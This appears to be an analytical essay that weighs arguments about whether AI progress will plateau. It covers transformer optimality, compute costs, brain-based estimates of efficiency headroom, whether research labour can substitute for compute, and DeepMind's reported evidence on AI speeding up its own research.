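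Some problems require many more steps at minimum. The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix are both sums of products that take one entry from every row and column, except that the determinant subtracts half of the products and the permanent adds them all. A computer can calculate the determinant in about n³ steps. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

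This result, known as VP ≠ VNP, settled a question that had been open since the late 1970s. With the best known methods, the work needed to compute a permanent roughly doubles with each added row. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds about ten rows to the largest permanent a computer can handle, but multiplies the number of rows in the largest determinant by ten. Marks's argument holds for the permanent, and the proof rules out an algorithm that would be an exception.

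The proof covers only exact answers, but a neural network needs only good approximations. Nobody has shown that predicting text requires anywhere near as much computation as today's models use.

### Is the transformer close to optimal?

Dettmers believes neural networks have nearly reached such a floor. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that useful computation requires gathering information from far away and then combining it locally into something new. In a transformer, attention gathers the information and the feed-forward block combines it. Dettmers considers the transformer "close to physically optimal" because it uses the simplest version of each step.

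He bases this on the claim that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That overstates the energy needed, which grows only in proportion to the length of the wire. His broader point still holds, because moving data now takes more resources relative to arithmetic than it used to.

The argument from there to an optimal architecture is much weaker. Showing that a design is nearly optimal requires an estimate of the least energy or data movement that any design could use for the same result. Ho and colleagues calculated such a bound for CMOS chips, but Dettmers offers none for architectures.

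The models of 2026 also count against his expectation of "very minimal gains" from ideas that modify attention. Compressed attention lets DeepSeek's V4-Pro store about a tenth as much as V3.2 for a million tokens of context, and the hybrid with recurrent layers that Merrill and colleagues trained needed 35% less training data than the original transformer.

Dettmers could answer that these are refinements, since both designs still gather distant information and process it locally. He allowed that research might improve the gathering step. But if "the transformer" includes compressed attention and recurrent layers, calling it nearly optimal doesn't rule out large savings.

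His second argument is that related ideas add little to each other because they tend to solve the same problem, while two unrelated ideas can have a much larger effect together than either has alone. He gives transformers and state-space models as an example of related ideas, and compares AI to theoretical physics, where he says most new work is incremental. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support the claim that related improvements overlap, since the small changes to the transformer they tested saved less together than their separate gains implied. These results don't rule out a larger gain from a less closely related idea, such as the step from LSTMs to transformers.

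### Does linear progress need exponential resources?

Dettmers also argues that each equal step of progress takes several times more resources than the one before. AI benchmark results fit this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Across models, each tenfold increase in training computation has gone with a rise of about 15 points on the index.

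According to Dettmers, this was affordable while GPUs improved exponentially, because developers got exponentially more computation for roughly constant increases in spending. He says GPUs have now stopped improving, so costs have to grow exponentially. He concluded in December 2025 that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained.

Costs were growing exponentially long before that. The computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, while computation per dollar has risen by only about 32% a year since the early 2010s. Spending on the largest training runs must therefore have roughly tripled each year, with better GPUs offsetting only a small part of the growth in computation. This casts doubt on his account of the history but strengthens his conclusion, since a cost that triples every year soon becomes unaffordable whether or not GPUs improve.

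He also leaves out a second source of exponential growth, better methods, which reduce the computation needed for the same result. A developer's effective computation can therefore grow even with fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of this growth for pretraining as about 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. If chips also become 30% more energy-efficient each year, effective computation would grow between 2- and 3.3-fold a year on a fixed electricity supply. The lower figure is probably the better guide if training runs stop growing, because the higher one comes from a period when they grew quickly.

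The first of Dettmers's two years has passed without a clear plateau, and the second ends in December 2027. Computing capacity at the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind's index of Gemini performance, built from 92 tests, has risen slightly faster since April 2026 than it did before. Dettmers's concern about cost is reasonable, though, because technology companies' cash is under strain.

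### The brain as a yardstick

Forethought reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates that, before reaching physical limits, better software alone could increase effective computation by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold), while improvements to current types of chips could increase it by only about two orders of magnitude.

Forethought's estimate assumes that a person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. It also assumes that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP if training compute kept growing as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each FLOP were equally useful in both cases, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.

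The remaining orders of magnitude come from ways a program could learn more efficiently than a brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and their study material could be much better. Brains also face biological constraints, and people can share what they know only through language. Forethought's researchers judge that these factors add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

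Both numbers in the first step are uncertain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP implies that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons don't perform FLOP, so this rate is a judgement about equivalence rather than a measurement. The first step would give three orders of magnitude instead of five if the true figure were 100 times higher, and seven if it were 100 times lower.

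The GPT-6 figure is also a guess. Outsiders can't easily check it even now that OpenAI has released the model, because data on the computation used to train models since 2024 are scarce. The comparison with the brain depends heavily on which model is used. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, only about three times the assumed human total, which leaves half an order of magnitude of room instead of five.

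This comparison doesn't show that V3 learns almost as efficiently as a person, because the two have very different abilities. V3 knows far more facts than anyone, while people learn new tasks from far fewer examples. The ratio of the two totals compares how much computation each used, but it is little help in estimating how much a better program would need to match either one. The lifetime total also leaves out the evolutionary search that shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years.

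The brain gives some reason to expect a lot of room for improvement, because it is a physical system that learns quickly from little data on about 20 watts. Dettmers, however, argues that human brains are as large as a pregnant woman's food supply allows, and that computers are approaching similar limits. But the brain is limited by the energy one body can supply, while Huawei's data centre at Horinger uses 170 megawatts, as much power as 8.5 million brains.

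How long a trillionfold of headroom would last depends on how quickly researchers could use it. It would last 12 years at a tenfold gain each year, 25 years at threefold, and 68 years at 1.5-fold, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs. Forethought calls its estimate rough and notes that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do.

### Can research effort replace computation?

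If chips stop improving, developers could try to compensate by hiring more researchers or running AI systems that do research. Whether that works depends on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. Researchers often use this formula, here with equal weight on the two inputs:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

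When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute × labour. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of research, then gets much more labour but no more compute.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
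| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and output has a ceiling however much labour the laboratory adds. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

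*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute is probably a good substitute for labour. The paper's estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

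They then tried a second version, which used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the bottom row of the table.

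The data can't show which version is right. There are 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs the second version is supposed to compare. It also puts training compute on both sides of that version's equation, which may push the estimate towards zero.

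Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. The two sources may define the categories differently, but their implied ratios of research to training compute differ 27-fold. An error of the same factor everywhere wouldn't change σ, but an error that varied over time could.

The first version is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They report that compute and labour remained substitutes in every check of it, but σ fell to 0.89, slightly below 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

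*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which both of them co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. The paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Could software progress sustain itself?

The answer matters most for forecasts in which AI systems do much of the research. In the extreme case, called a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating even though the number of chips and people stays the same. Whitfill and Wu conclude that this is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below.

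Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a different result with a σ below 1. He divides research into many tasks to study how well AI researchers can replace human ones. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

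He calculates a return for each, and both have to be above 1. He estimates that efficiency has recently improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives a return of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. By this estimate, each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to keep progress going.

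The capability estimate relies on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli converts it into the share of research work that AI can do, counts only the growth that comes from better software, and gets a return of 3.45.

In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too uncertain. The largest uncertainty by far is how quickly efficiency improves.

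He took his σ of 0.61 from a model by Epoch AI and allowed a range from 0 to 0.83. The value makes little difference in his model, because the capability return would still be 1.35 if σ were zero. But he counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately leaves out the compute they need for experiments, so his result doesn't contradict Whitfill and Wu's second version. If large experiments are the bottleneck, many efficient AI researchers could still spend most of their time waiting for results.

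*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a simpler test of whether progress would sustain itself. If the return to research is 1 and each 2.7-fold increase in effective computation adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, each extra point must make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so the reported gain is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

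The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. But it is likely rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI systems may also speed up some kinds of research much more than others. The paper predicts the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as with kernels, and smaller gains where it takes many, as with architectures. Suppose two parts of a system each take half of the computation. If AI research cuts one part's computation to almost nothing, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would then slow unless AI also became good at improving the other part.

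### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind has published some of the few figures from inside a leading company. Its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but in September AI agents completed only 11.9% of code changes without human guidance or edits, up from 7.5% in April.

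People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. Better ideas would be most likely to save computation in these parts of research. The conclusion about acceleration is more informed opinion than measurement, because it relies partly on interviews with only 12 senior staff.

The index of Gemini's abilities rose by 0.118 points per month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% faster growth is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind credited greater investment and more compute rather than AI's help with the research.

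In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may be compatible, because AI could have begun to help noticeably in the weeks between them, or could be speeding up releases without making each model much better. The October report does give figures, but they fit a modest acceleration about as well as no acceleration.
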